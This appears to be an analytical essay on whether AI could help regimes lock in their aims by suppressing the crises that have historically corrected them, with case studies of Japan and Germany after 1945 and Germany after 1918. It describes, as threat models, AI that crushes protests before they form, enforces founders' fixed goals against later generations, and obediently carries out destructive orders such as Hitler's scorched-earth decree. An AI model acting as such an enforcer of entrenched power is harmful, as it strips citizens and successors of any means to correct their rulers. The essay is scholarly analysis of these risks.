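His comparisons are weaker evidence about values than about domination. The values of firms and nations change partly because new people join them, but this regime would have replaced most of its people with copies of an AI. Software changes largely because its owners edit it, and a regime could refuse to edit its AI's goals. However, a state that never altered its systems would fall behind rivals that did, and each major alteration risks changing a goal by accident.

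The argument from rivals is also much weaker if defence becomes far easier than attack, the case MacAskill considers. Whether it does depends on future weapons, and neither writer can say much about those.

Hanson also warns that a central authority strong enough to limit competition between nations could lock in its own values. MacAskill's idea of countries building their AI to obey a shared treaty is open to this objection. A treaty that reliably prevented war would save many lives, but it would also protect every regime that signed it from defeat.

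Rivals can also be useful to a regime. Farrell infers from Yang's results that autocracies have a hidden dependence on freer countries, whose people produce the more honest information that the autocracies' AI needs. Yang and Roberts (2023) likewise say in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies helps the AI that authoritarian governments use for repression. A regime that conquered the world would never again face invasion, but nobody outside its control would be left to speak freely. It could keep the old archives, though they would become less useful as people's language and complaints changed.

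### Small disturbances and large ones

A regime might defeat its rivals, gather good data and still be heading for a crisis. Taleb and Treverton (2015), in *The Calm Before the Storm*, argue that moderate recent volatility is a better sign of a country's future stability than a long period of calm. Their main example is Syria, which in early 2011 looked much safer than Lebanon. Lebanon had been through fifteen years of civil war and, in 2005, the assassination of a former prime minister. By the end of 2013, more than 100,000 people had died in Syria's own civil war, while Lebanon had taken in Syrian refugees without collapsing. Taleb and Treverton think Lebanon's conflicts had forced it to decentralise and share power among its sects, whereas Syria's rulers had maintained calm without fixing the country's underlying weaknesses.

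In Global Observatory's *Risk and Robustness* (2014), Taleb compares this to fires. He says that avoiding small fires doesn't prevent big ones, and that the more you compress small variations, the more you can cause a crash. An AI that broke up every protest at the planning stage would compress those variations more thoroughly than any secret police has.

Syria and Lebanon were chosen with hindsight, so they don't prove much, and Syria doesn't fit well with the signs of fragility that Taleb and Treverton list. Those signs include an undiversified economy, excessive debt and no history of surviving shocks. Before the war, Syria's economy was spread across farming, industry, retail and tourism, its foreign debt was low, and the regime had survived an uprising in Hama in 1982. Once the war began, Bashar al-Assad held power until December 2024. Lebanon defaulted on its debt in 2020, so its turbulence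 hadn't made it very sturdy.

The mechanism is more convincing than the example, provided the AI suppresses disturbances without dealing with their causes. If workers protest because nobody has paid them, the regime can arrest them or make their employer pay. Paying them removes the cause, so no grievance is left to build up. But the regime can't remove the cause when people object to one-party rule, because that would mean giving up a basic aim. An AI that preserves the regime's aims would always have to suppress these people or talk them out of their objection.

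It isn't clear that such grievances accumulate as dead wood does in a forest. People may stay angry for decades, or they may give up and raise children who have never considered an alternative. Even if grievances do accumulate, suppressing small crises could make the regime safer. Ten small crises that each had a 5% chance of ending it would together have about a 40% chance. If an AI suppressed all ten and one large crisis followed, the regime would be safer as long as that crisis had less than a 40% chance of ending it.

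*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) suggests that surveillance can also create discontent, because people who know that the state is watching and censoring them may trust it less. It reports that recorded incidents of dissent in China have continued to rise as digital control has deepened, which counts against the idea that AI has already silenced the country. On Taleb and Treverton's theory, however, frequent small protests over wages and land might be helping the regime survive by letting it find problems while they are still small.

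### Rarer or later crises

These writers all accept that AI may make autocracies less vulnerable. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that digital surveillance can identify opponents and discourage people from speaking, and that AI works well when the state already has a suspect. Carrozza and colleagues allow that AI may be preventing some protests. Weber cites research showing that regimes which rely on digital repression last longer than those that don't. This may be partly because stronger regimes can afford more of the technology, but he plainly expects the technology to help.

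The sceptics disagree with MacAskill and Finnveden about whether the risk of collapse can keep falling towards zero. The sceptics' arguments imply that it can't, because some threats will stay hidden, some crowds will form without warning and some rivals will be strong enough to win. But if the remaining risk is low, a regime could still last a very long time. A regime with a 10% chance of falling each decade will last about a century on average. If AI cut that chance to 1% but no further, the average would be about a thousand years under the same aims.

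## The case that crises correct badly and other routes matter more

A crisis can bring down a regime without improving what comes next. Defeat in 1918 ended the German monarchy, and fifteen years later the country had a government with far worse aims. A lost war or an empty treasury may remove the people in charge, but their successors' aims depend on who is ready to take over and what they believe. If correction depends mostly on these things, an AI that absorbed crises would prevent less correction than it seems to.

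This argument challenges two of the three premises. It holds that crises have not been the main source of correction, and that other sources would remain without them. Most of its support comes from philosophers of moral progress who weren't writing about AI. They mainly study what societies permit and forbid, such as slavery, so their evidence bears only indirectly on regimes' basic aims.

### What people want when they are afraid

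In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality, which extends basic concern to those outside one's own group, a luxury good. They think it becomes widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions in which human psychology evolved: great physical insecurity, a high threat of disease, severe competition between groups for resources, and a lack of institutions for peaceful cooperation.

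A lost war can bring back most of that list within a year. So a crisis may free a country to choose new aims just when its people are most inclined to choose cruel ones.

The danger doesn't have to be real, because people react the same way if a leader convinces them that it is. Before the Second World War, many people in Germany, Italy and Japan believed that nations had to dominate others or be subjugated and eventually die out. Buchanan and Powell suggest that the Great Depression, which had spread through trade and finance, made people receptive to the related belief that a country must control all the resources it needs within its own borders. They also describe a Third Reich manual that instructed teachers to instil the Golden Rule in their pupils and to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades.

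Buchanan and Powell's theory predicts the most trouble where people stay hungry and frightened for years, and less where somebody quickly restores order and the food supply. It doesn't imply that every crisis ends badly, and they don't claim their case is conclusive. Sauer (2019) is more pessimistic, arguing that if inclusive morality needs favourable conditions, it is unrealistic in the harsh conditions where it matters most.

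An AI that absorbed crises might do some good by accident, because growing up without invasion or famine favours inclusive values. But rulers sometimes prefer a frightened population, and a persuasive AI could invent an enemy to frighten it. Citizens with inclusive values would also need some way to influence the regime's aims.

### How slavery ended

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has studied how people without power gain that kind of influence. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), she asks how anyone can know that the near-worldwide rejection of slavery was moral learning, without assuming that today's beliefs are correct. As a pragmatist, she answers by looking at how the change came about. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she names two processes that give people reason to trust the result: the reduction of bias, and "experiments in living", in which people test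 a norm by living under it. Philip Kitcher, another pragmatist, similarly treats moral progress as solving the problems people have in living together, rather than as getting closer to a fixed ideal.

Anderson thinks that unaccountable power is a major source of bias. Her example, which Tam recounts in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, is Nicolas de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment thinker who opposed slavery and understood that universal human rights ruled it out. He still wanted emancipation to be gradual, because he imagined that freed slaves would form mobs and take revenge. He also imagined that masters who had raped and murdered slaves could teach them to use freedom responsibly.

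Better arguments wouldn't have helped Condorcet much, since he already accepted the principle. Anderson gives more credit to enslaved people's resistance. In the French Caribbean and the American South they escaped, broke tools and fought back, and the authorities responded by granting some rights, such as Saturday afternoons off and a way to file complaints against masters. In a passage Tam quotes, Anderson says the powerful won't really listen "until they no longer have the power to routinely enforce their desires."

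This partly supports the writers who credit crises. Slavery ended through a revolution in Haiti and a civil war in the United States. But Anderson's condition can be met without threatening the regime's survival. Her other examples include the boycotts and road occupations of the American civil rights movement, which forced officials to negotiate without endangering the American system of government.

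Unfortunately, an AI that could withstand a general strike could easily withstand a boycott too. A ruler who needed nobody's labour or loyalty would have more unaccountable power than anyone has ever had. If Anderson is right, he would also be unusually biased in judging his own aims.

AI might be more useful for experiments in living, because it could measure their effects quickly and in detail, but somebody still has to decide what counts as success. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) looks at Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, which all tried systems of free labour after slavery. Many white observers saw freed people refusing to work long hours and concluded that they weren't fit for freedom. The freed people were resting, growing food for themselves and spending time with their families. By contesting the terms of their work, they won more freedom than many white abolitionists'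 arguments would have given them. An AI whose goal was sugar production would have counted the shorter hours as a failure, however good its data were.

Tam doubts that Anderson's account fits Britain, which outlawed its slave trade in 1807. She says Parliament wasn't responding to a crisis or to national economic interest. Most of the campaigners were white Britons, and enslaved people in the colonies had no equal or direct part in the movement. By then it was arguably common knowledge that slavery was wrong, so Tam thinks the campaigners succeeded by turning the trade into a matter of national honour.

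If she is right, people can abandon a terrible practice out of shame, even when nobody has weakened them. But the British campaigners could print pamphlets, hold public meetings and send mass petitions to a parliament that had to take notice. They also changed only one policy of a regime that otherwise carried on as before. Their success may also have been lucky. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown says that no earlier society produced a lasting moral campaign against slavery, which suggests that abolition was far from inevitable.

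### A new ruler

The other routes work by changing someone's mind, so they matter only if that person controls the regime's aims. Living rulers have that control under ruler-directed AI but may not under fixed-goal AI.

Caplan puts the most weight on succession. In extracts from his essay on totalitarianism published by Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao's death. His explanation, in Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, is that revolutions favour bloodthirsty risk-takers who believe in the cause, while stable regimes attract careerists, who are more cautious and more squeamish. After two generations, the careerists vastly outnumber the believers. The blog Abandoned Footnotes describes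 a similar sequence in East Germany, where Erich Honecker followed Walter Ulbricht and offered people more material security and less ideology.

Caplan (2010) concludes that Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power", and thinks that Stalin, in the same position, would have kept power by murdering a few million people.

Some of this pattern is probably regression to the mean, since Stalin and Mao are famous for being extreme and almost any successor would have looked mild. Caplan also thinks China was very lucky to get Deng, but Joseph Torigian disagrees in Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023). He says the party, including Mao's named successor Hua Guofeng, broadly agreed after the Cultural Revolution that it needed drastic change. On his account they wanted to save the revolution, which makes them more like Lenin in 1921 than the Soviet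 leaders of 1990. Khrushchev and Deng made their countries much less deadly, but both kept one-party rule, so succession has a better record of softening a regime's methods than of changing its most basic aim.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman finds statistical evidence that higher national income leads to more democratic government over 10 to 20 years, mostly after the incumbent leader has lost power. In the short run, faster growth helps the leader survive. He also finds that leaders grow more conservative the longer they rule, and that newer leaders are more willing to risk political reform. An AI that kept the economy growing and the ruler in office would hold back the political change that growth might otherwise bring.

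If AI prevented coups and revolts, old age would become the main way dictators lost power, and a cure for ageing would then extend their rule by far more than the four years Sandberg estimated.

Even if rulers kept dying, AI could make their successors less likely to change course. It could help a ruler test possible heirs for doubts about the regime. Caplan thinks Gorbachev had to choose between losing power and mass murder. AI could spare a squeamish heir that choice by stopping protests before they formed. The heir might then never have to order a massacre, and so never discover that he was unwilling to.

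Gorbachev's own colleagues tried to overthrow him in August 1991. A reformer who inherited an AI that obeyed the ruler would be in a stronger position, because disloyal generals would have no army to use against him. An AI with the fixed goal of protecting one-party rule, however, would block the same reforms.

### Richer neighbours

Caplan thinks foreign example and succession work together. A totalitarian regime has to choose its future leaders carefully to last. But it also has to let them learn about freer countries, or it will fall dangerously far behind its rivals. What they learn may destroy their faith in the system.

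AI could free a regime from this dilemma by studying foreign science and copying foreign machines while future leaders stayed at home and read only what the regime approved. The regime might also become rich enough that its people were no longer impressed by the shops in neighbouring countries, although they might still be impressed by the freedom there.

A ruler with a ruler-directed AI could still ask why people in another country seemed happier, and act on the answer. A fixed-goal AI would learn only better methods from other countries' success. If a democracy grew more food, for example, the AI would copy its irrigation methods without adopting elections.

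This route also depends on the existence of other countries. Caplan therefore sees any movement towards world government as the great political danger, and any technology that helps solve the problem of succession as the great technological danger.

### A new generation

The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die, not because they change their minds. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If it does, moral progress needs newcomers whose moral views nobody has fixed too firmly in advance. Parents and schools have always tried to pass on their values, with mixed results, but people who could design AI systems, and perhaps eventually their own children, might succeed completely.

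Adults might also make their own values permanent. MacAskill gives the example of a political extremist who proves his loyalty by altering his mind so that he can never stop supporting his party.

Generational change has usually also depended on young people eventually getting the important jobs. Gorbachev's generation could change the Soviet Union because its members had risen through the party. If AI systems ran the ministries and the army, most young people would never hold a post that let them change anything. Under ruler-directed AI, the only young people whose values mattered would be those in line to rule. A fixed-goal AI could keep enforcing its founders' aims after every living person had rejected them.

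A government that wanted to keep this route open could reserve senior posts for people and periodically retrain its AI on what the current generation believes. A government that mainly wanted to protect its aims would avoid both.

### Advisers who tell the truth

An AI adviser has no career or family to protect, so it could tell a dictator things that no official would dare to say.

An honest adviser could change a ruler's aims if they rested on a factual mistake. For example, a persecution might depend on the belief that some minority is plotting against the country, and the adviser could show him that there was no plot. But Anderson's work suggests that he might not accept the correction, because Condorcet's errors were convenient for people in Condorcet's position.

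In Forethought's essay, MacAskill gives two more reasons for doubt. He says that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to defend their views against opponents, and a dictator can avoid such debate entirely. He also thinks that people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A sadist who persecutes people for pleasure isn't making a factual mistake that an honest adviser could correct, and the adviser's accurate advice on how to stay in power would help him.

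An AI with a fixed goal could act on the truth only if its goal allowed it to. If the founders had told it to keep the party in power, nothing it learned about the party would make it stop. But *AGI and Lock-in* also gives the example of an AI that always does what a particular group of people would have wanted. If the founders had persecuted a minority because of an imaginary plot, such an AI might conclude that they would have stopped once they knew the facts, or it might equally conclude that they would have found another excuse.

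### Procedures for changing the aims

New York State asks its voters every twenty years whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution. They voted no in 1977, 1997 and 2017. A scheduled review guarantees that people can consider a change without waiting for a disaster, but not that they will adopt it.

Scheduled review is the one route that fixed-goal AI could protect better than ruler-directed AI. A ruler who expected to lose a review vote could tell a ruler-directed AI to cancel it, and the AI would obey. If the review were written into a fixed-goal AI's goal, the AI would hold the vote on time, count it honestly and carry out the result, even if the current ruler objected.

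*AGI and Lock-in* raises the possibility of an institution that is stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Finnveden and his co-authors think this would plausibly be good. They would like some things, such as basic human rights, to be safe for a very long time, and they argue that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values.

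In the Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that a regime could reload the original copy of its AI to check that later copies still had the same goals. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. The ghosts would keep the country under the founders' control if the founders had written only fixed rules, but they would also defend a procedure for amending those rules if the founders had included one.

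Such a procedure would be hard to write. Voters whose schools and news all came from the regime's AI might approve the existing aims every time, so the goal would have to protect free debate as well as the vote. Voters might also choose worse aims. The founders could prevent any vote from changing a few rights, but then nobody could correct the founders' mistakes about those rights.

Moral reflection might be even harder to protect. *AGI and Lock-in* says that an institution determined to keep its values could forbid any reasoning that might change them, but that this would halt progress in philosophy. An institution that allowed such reasoning would have to distinguish changes of mind it should respect from value drift it should prevent.

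A regime with bad aims would have little reason to try any of this. The same paper suggests that people who are very unsure what the future should look like might want to protect the conditions that let later generations decide, but such people probably need correcting less than most.

Ruler-directed AI may also not stay ruler-directed. Any ruler who distrusted his heirs could order it to enforce his own aims after his death, and a founder would have good reason to distrust them if Caplan is right that successors tend to be milder. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a society with some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year will eventually enter one. The same applies to a line of rulers. If each of ten rulers had a 10% chance of permanently fixing the regime's aims, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them did.

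## Defeat: Japan and Germany after 1945

Japan and Germany are the best-known cases of a crisis correcting a country's aims. In 1941 both had governments that sought conquest, and by 1955 Japan and West Germany were parliamentary democracies that threatened no other country. A government that loses a war mainly learns that its methods have failed. The victors, and Japanese and Germans who had never shared the old aims, brought about much of the rest of the change. If defeat alone had caused the change, an AI that prevented defeat would have prevented the correction too.

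### What Japan's leaders tried to keep

Japan's wartime leaders wanted to dominate China and take the oil, rubber and tin of Southeast Asia, creating an empire they called the Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere. They also had an older aim of preserving the *kokutai*, or national polity, in which sovereignty belonged to the emperor.

By August 1945 they couldn't keep both. The Supreme War Council, an inner cabinet of six men, had to decide unanimously. According to American Heritage, all but one were current or former admirals and generals. They met on the morning of 9 August, three days after the bombing of Hiroshima and a few hours after the Soviet Union had attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria.

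All six wanted the emperor to keep his throne. Prime Minister Suzuki, Foreign Minister Togo and Navy Minister Yonai would accept the Allies' terms, the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, on that condition alone. The war minister and the two chiefs of staff wanted three more, according to History News Network: little or no occupation, Japanese control of war crimes trials, and Japanese control of disarmament. Without these they preferred to fight on the home islands, hoping to inflict enough casualties to get better terms.

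Although the council was split three to three, Suzuki told the emperor's adviser that it had agreed on all four conditions. According to the National WWII Museum, a former prime minister and a former foreign minister then persuaded Emperor Hirohito that the Allies would treat such an offer as a refusal. Just before midnight the council met again in his presence, and he sided with Togo. Japan's acceptance still reserved the emperor's prerogatives as sovereign ruler. The Allies replied that he would be subject to their commander, and Hirohito had to intervene a second time on 14 August.

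Historians disagree about which shock mattered most. Asada Sadao and Richard Frank think the Hiroshima bomb had more effect than the Soviet attack. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* that the Soviet attack had more effect, but that neither was decisive by itself. He says the immediate cause of surrender was the emperor's decision, which a small part of the elite engineered. On either account, a few people had to bypass the council's rules before the disaster could change policy.

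When forced to choose, Japan's leaders gave up the empire and kept the throne, which suggests that preserving the throne was their more basic aim. Yonai privately called the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack "God's gifts" because they offered an excuse to surrender while hostility to the emperor and his government was growing at home (Taipei Times, 2005, reporting translations of his remarks). His reasoning resembles Lenin's in 1921. The surrender ended a programme of conquest, but the men who chose it wanted above all to save the existing order.

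### What the old elite would have changed

A constitutional draft from the following winter is the best evidence of how far that elite would have gone on its own. The government had set up a committee under Matsumoto Jōji, a legal scholar and cabinet minister, to consider revising the 1889 constitution. In February 1946 he gave the occupation authorities a 34-point outline, the National Diet Library's *Gist of the Revision of the Constitution*. The constitution Japan adopted nine months later was very different.

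| | Constitution of 1889 | Matsumoto's outline | Constitution of 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Emperor | Emperor | People |
| Position of the emperor | "Sacred and inviolable" | "Supreme and inviolable" | Symbol of the state, with no powers of government |
| Armed forces | Army and navy under the emperor's command | Armed forces whose organisation parliament sets by law | None |
| Going to war | Emperor decides | Emperor needs parliament's consent, or a standing committee's in an emergency | Japan renounces war |
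| Citizens' rights | Ordinary laws can limit them | Ordinary laws can limit them | Fundamental rights that bind parliament |
| Amendments | Emperor proposes, parliament votes | Members of parliament can also propose, emperor must consent | Two-thirds of both houses, then a referendum |

Under the old constitution, the chiefs of staff answered to the emperor rather than the cabinet, so the army could start fighting in China without the cabinet's approval. Matsumoto's changes would have made ministers answerable to parliament even for the command of the armed forces, and a minister who lost a vote of confidence would normally have had to resign. This counts as a partial correction because it would have given voters more power over their rulers. But the changes would mostly have repaired the arrangements that had led Japan into a disastrous war, and they would have left the emperor sovereign.

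American officials in the occupation's Government Section made the same objection in a memorandum of 12 February, *Comments on the Document "Gist of the Revision of the Constitution"* (1946). They wrote that changing "sacred" to "supreme" left sovereignty "wholly vested in the Emperor". He could still block any constitutional amendment. They added that earlier governments had used phrases such as "within the limits of the law" to take people's rights away, and that Matsumoto had kept such limits. The officials weren't neutral, because they had just written their own constitution and were about to present it. Still, their main objections hold up when checked against Matsumoto's outline.

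Matsumoto might have conceded more. The National Diet Library notes that the cabinet had not approved the outline as its official proposal and planned to hear the Americans' opinion before writing one. In January he had also prepared a *Tentative Revision of the Meiji Constitution (Plan B)*, with alternative wordings for the article on sovereignty. But he wrote the outline in a country full of American troops, after a surrender that committed Japan to democratic reform. Without an occupation to satisfy, he and the cabinet would probably have offered less, so the outline is a reasonable guess at the most they would have changed on their own.

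### The draft that replaced it

General Douglas MacArthur, the Allied commander, had stopped waiting by then. A newspaper printed one of the committee's drafts on 1 February, and two days later he told his Government Section to write a constitution. The section finished in little more than a week and handed the text to Japanese ministers on 13 February. The draft made the people sovereign and the emperor a symbol, and it abolished the armed forces. Courtney Whitney, who ran the section, told the ministers that accepting it would help protect the emperor, whom some of the Allies wanted to put on trial. He added that MacArthur might take the draft directly to the public if the cabinet refused.

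The cabinet gave way, and to save the emperor the government gave up his sovereignty, which it had tried to preserve in August. The National Diet Library records that two Japanese officials began a new version on 27 February, based on the American text, and finished it on 5 March after arguing through the night with the occupation's staff. The government announced the outline the next day.

The first parliament elected with women's votes debated the draft that summer, amended it and passed it. The constitution took effect in May 1947. In Article 9 the Japanese people renounce war as a sovereign right and declare that they will never maintain land, sea or air forces.

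The occupation therefore decided what the new aims would be, but it didn't have to invent all of them. In *The Birth of Japan's Postwar Constitution* (1997), the historian Koseki Shōichi stresses Japanese contributions. In December 1945, a private group of scholars and journalists had published a draft that made the people sovereign and confined the emperor to ceremonies. Government Section staff studied it before writing their own. Japanese legislators later added a right to a minimum standard of living. So popular sovereignty had Japanese advocates from the start, but they had no influence over the cabinet until the Americans took up the idea.

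John Dower's *Embracing Defeat* (1999) explains why the public accepted so much change so quickly. Many Japanese were exhausted and felt the military had deceived them, and they took up peace and democracy as their own causes. Dower also criticizes the occupation for governing through the existing bureaucracy and shielding the emperor from questions about his responsibility for the war. Many senior officials kept their posts and served aims they would never have chosen.

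Japan didn't fully adopt every new aim. It founded the Self-Defense Forces in 1954, and governments have had to explain ever since how these fit with Article 9. Popular sovereignty has been much more secure. Japan went more than 75 years without amending the constitution, and by 2005 even those who wanted to rewrite the American text didn't want to return to Matsumoto's. The Nakasone Peace Institute (2005), a conservative think tank, proposed a replacement that made the emperor head of state but still placed sovereignty in the people.

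### A regime that never reconsidered

Germany's leaders made no such bargain. The day before he killed himself, Hitler dictated a testament in which he told his successors to uphold the race laws. The Museum of Tolerance's *Problems of Political Reeducation in West Germany, 1945-1960* quotes the Allies' agreement at Yalta in February 1945 to "wipe out the Nazi party, Nazi laws, organisations and institutions". The Allies arrested the last Nazi government in May 1945 and then governed Germany themselves. An international court at Nuremberg tried 22 leading Nazis and acquitted three.

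Germany's leaders were replaced without rethinking their aims. Ordinary Germans may have rethought theirs, and from October 1945 the American army's survey staff interviewed people in the American occupation zone, choosing them from lists of ration-card holders. One recurring question was whether National Socialism had been a bad idea or a good idea badly carried out.

In November 1945, after the death camps had become public knowledge, 53% of Germans surveyed called National Socialism a good idea badly carried out and 41% called it a bad idea. By July 1946, 48% called it a bad idea and 42% a good one badly carried out. Opinion had reversed again by August 1947, when 55% chose the good idea and 35% the bad one, as German History in Documents and Images' *Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism* shows. The first surveys each covered only about 330 to 470 people, so the 1945 figures could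 easily be off by five points. Samples had grown to about 1,500 by the summer of 1946 and about 3,000 by 1947, so the change between those two summers is too large to be sampling error.

People may also have softened their answers for an interviewer from the occupying power. The survey staff tested this in West Berlin in November 1948 by sending out two teams, one of which said it worked for a German institute. The two teams got answers that differed by an average of 6.6 points, with some of the largest gaps on questions about Nazism and militarism. If Germans were hiding sympathy for Nazism from the Americans, the real shares were even higher than the surveys found.

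The question is a poor measure of support for racial murder, though, because someone could call National Socialism a good idea while thinking mainly of jobs and order. In 1951 almost half of West Germans still named 1933 to 1939 as the time when things had gone best for Germany, and History Today's *Good Times, Bad Times* connects this with memories of falling unemployment and a booming economy. But the Americans also asked about race, and in December 1946 they classed 39% of respondents as antisemites. Although total defeat had discredited Hitler and the war, much of what he had stood for still had support.

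Hunger and resentment may explain why opinion got worse after 1946. The winter of 1946–47 was cold and food was short, and Buchanan and Powell expect concern for outsiders to shrink in such conditions. Satisfaction with denazification, the programme for removing Nazis from important jobs, fell from about half of people in the first winter to about a sixth in January 1949. The start of the Cold War also mattered. The *OMGUS Survey on the Choice between National Socialism and Communism (1946–49)* found that, when people were asked to choose between National Socialism, communism and neither, the share choosing National Socialism rose from around 15% in 1946 to 40% in February 1949.

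### When German opinion moved

Opinion was still no better in the early 1950s. *Nationalism Increases*, a newspaper report of January 1953, describes an American survey in which approval of Hitler's regime had risen over the previous 18 months. The large changes came later. The Allensbach institute, a West German polling organisation, asked four times whether it was better for Germany to have no Jews in the country. The Landschaftsverband Rheinland's *Coming to Terms with the Past* gives the answers:

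| Date | Better | Not better | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1952 | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| April 1956 | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| May 1958 | 22% | 38% | 40% |
| May 1963 | 18% | 40% | 42% |

The share giving the antisemitic answer halved in just over ten years, but 18 years after the war most West Germans still wouldn't say that Jews belonged in their country. The institute also asked whether Hitler would have been one of the greatest statesmen of the age if not for the war. Between May 1959 and June 1961, the share who said yes fell from 41% to 30%. The share who said no hardly changed, while "don't know" answers rose from 17% to 26%. Some former admirers may only have been learning to keep quiet, but that matters too, because children who never hear a view praised are less likely to adopt it.

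West Germans came to support the new political system before they turned against the old ideas. *Political Perspectives in Germany* (Richard Merritt, 1980) reviews the American surveys of 1949 to 1955 and finds that West Germans widely accepted the new institutions and Konrad Adenauer, the first chancellor. They had rejected the Nazi party and its leaders, and they also wanted to put the whole period behind them. Merritt notes that democracy had taken hold "in a formal sense".

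Prosperity probably did a lot to make the new republic popular. West Germany had full employment by 1955, and its people could compare the republic with both the Nazi years and communist East Germany. *The Decay of Support for Monarchy and the Hitler Regime* (Boynton and Loewenberg, 1974) argues that support for a system of government depends partly on the alternatives people see. The effects of prosperity are hard to separate from those of time, since incomes rose while older Germans were dying and younger ones were going through new schools. In 1947, time alone would not have seemed likely to erode support for Nazism, because people under 30, many of whom had gone to school under Hitler, were among the most likely (68%) to call National Socialism a good idea.

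### Aims that voters could not remove

West Germany's founders acted without waiting for public opinion to improve. In May 1949 a council of 65 delegates from the state parliaments adopted the Basic Law, the country's constitution, and the occupying powers approved it. There was no referendum. The delegates remembered that a two-thirds majority in parliament could change anything in the 1919 constitution, and that in March 1933, with the Communist deputies in prison or in hiding, Hitler had used such a majority to let his cabinet make laws by itself.

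West Germany's Basic Law contains some principles that no majority can change. Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which protect human dignity and make Germany a democratic, social and federal state in which all authority comes from the people. It also protects the division of the country into states and their part in making laws. The Basic Law also lets the Constitutional Court ban parties that try to destroy the democratic order. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952, when many Germans still thought well of the Nazi years.

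The clause is a mild form of lock-in, and it protected better aims than much of the public held. It resembles a fixed-goal AI, but it works only because judges enforce it and governments obey them, and both change over time. Article 146 also allows the German people to replace the Basic Law with a new constitution, although lawyers dispute whether the protected principles would still bind them. A fixed-goal AI could enforce its founders' text far more strictly, whether the founders were the delegates of 1949 or the Nazi leadership.

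### Germany after 1918

Germany's defeat in 1918 shows what can happen when the victors go home. That autumn, Germany's generals told the government that it had to ask for an armistice. Sailors mutinied, the mutiny spread to soldiers and workers, and on 9 November the monarchy fell. Within a year Germany had a democratic constitution that Germans had written themselves. This was a correction by the standard of giving people more power to remove their rulers, and a bigger one than Matsumoto proposed for Japan in 1946.

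The Weimar Republic didn't last, partly because many Germans never accepted that the army had lost. German troops were still on foreign soil when the fighting stopped, and the Allies occupied only the Rhineland, in the west. Civilians signed the armistice that the generals had demanded. A year later Field Marshal Hindenburg, the army's former commander, told a parliamentary inquiry that the army had been stabbed in the back, and nationalists spent the next decade blaming socialists and Jews for the defeat. Most of the old judges, officials and officers had kept their posts. Hindenburg won the presidency in 1925 and made Hitler chancellor in 1933.

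The Depression was also a cause, perhaps a bigger one than the myth. Hitler's party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928, ten years after the armistice, and became the largest party only after the Depression had put millions out of work. If the economy had grown through the 1930s as it did through the 1950s, the republic might well have survived without an occupation.

| | Germany after 1918 | Germany after 1945 | Japan after 1945 |
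|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat that nobody could deny | No | Yes | Yes, though Japan surrendered before an invasion |
| Occupation | Rhineland only | Whole country, with direct military government at first | Whole country, through Japanese ministries |
| People ready with other aims | Yes | Yes | Yes, but outside the cabinet |
| Recovery | About five years, then the Depression | Rapid in the west from 1948 | Rapid from about 1950 |
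| Time before another severe crisis | About ten years | Decades | Decades |

Three cases can't show which of these conditions were necessary, and Japan and West Germany did unusually well for countries where foreigners replaced or remade the regime. But the cases suggest that defeat removed the old leaders or forced them to bargain, occupation stopped those leaders' allies from setting the terms, and recovery gave the new system time to win people over. Both countries also had people ready to run it. Giles describes how politicians from the Centre Party, a Catholic party that Hitler had closed down in 1933, joined with Protestants after the war to form a new party. Adenauer was one of these Centre Party politicians.

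### What an AI would have to prevent

An AI that kept a regime out of a losing war would remove all of these conditions. But better forecasts might not have stopped Japan's leaders from attacking in 1941, after the United States cut off their oil. That summer the government's own Total War Research Institute had simulated the war and concluded that Japan would lose, and the war minister, Tojo Hideki, dismissed the result as a desk exercise. An AI would need enough influence to make such leaders listen, or enough power to win the war for them.

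But a regime may be able to protect its aims even if it loses a war, as long as it loses on good terms. The Japanese military's conditions for surrender on 9 August 1945, which included little or no occupation and no foreign judges, were close to such terms. Japan couldn't get them because the Allies were able to destroy it. A regime whose AI made invasion harder, for example with drone swarms or underground factories, might get them. It would lose territory and perhaps its empire, but it would write its own reforms, which would probably resemble Matsumoto's outline.

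This makes the second premise, that AI could absorb crises, easier to satisfy in the case of war, because an AI could be less capable and still turn a total defeat into a limited one than if it had to prevent every defeat. Nuclear weapons may already provide much of this protection, since no enemy has ever conquered and occupied a country that had them. Occupation therefore probably stopped being a way to correct nuclear powers long before anyone worried about AI, and AI would matter more to regimes without nuclear weapons.

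A limited defeat can still bring down a government. The German monarchy fell in 1918 because sailors and soldiers stopped obeying, and an army of obedient machines wouldn't have mutinied. So AI would make a regime's aims less likely to change, both by limiting the defeat and by preventing the revolt that a limited defeat can set off.

Some regimes would refuse a limited defeat even if an AI could arrange one. Hitler preferred ruin to terms, and an AI under his direction would have helped him fight on. In March 1945 he ordered the destruction of Germany's own industry and transport, but his armaments minister, Albert Speer, obstructed the order with the help of local officials. Machines built to obey would have carried it out. Germany's aims would still have changed, but the people building the new country would have had much less industry and transport to work with.

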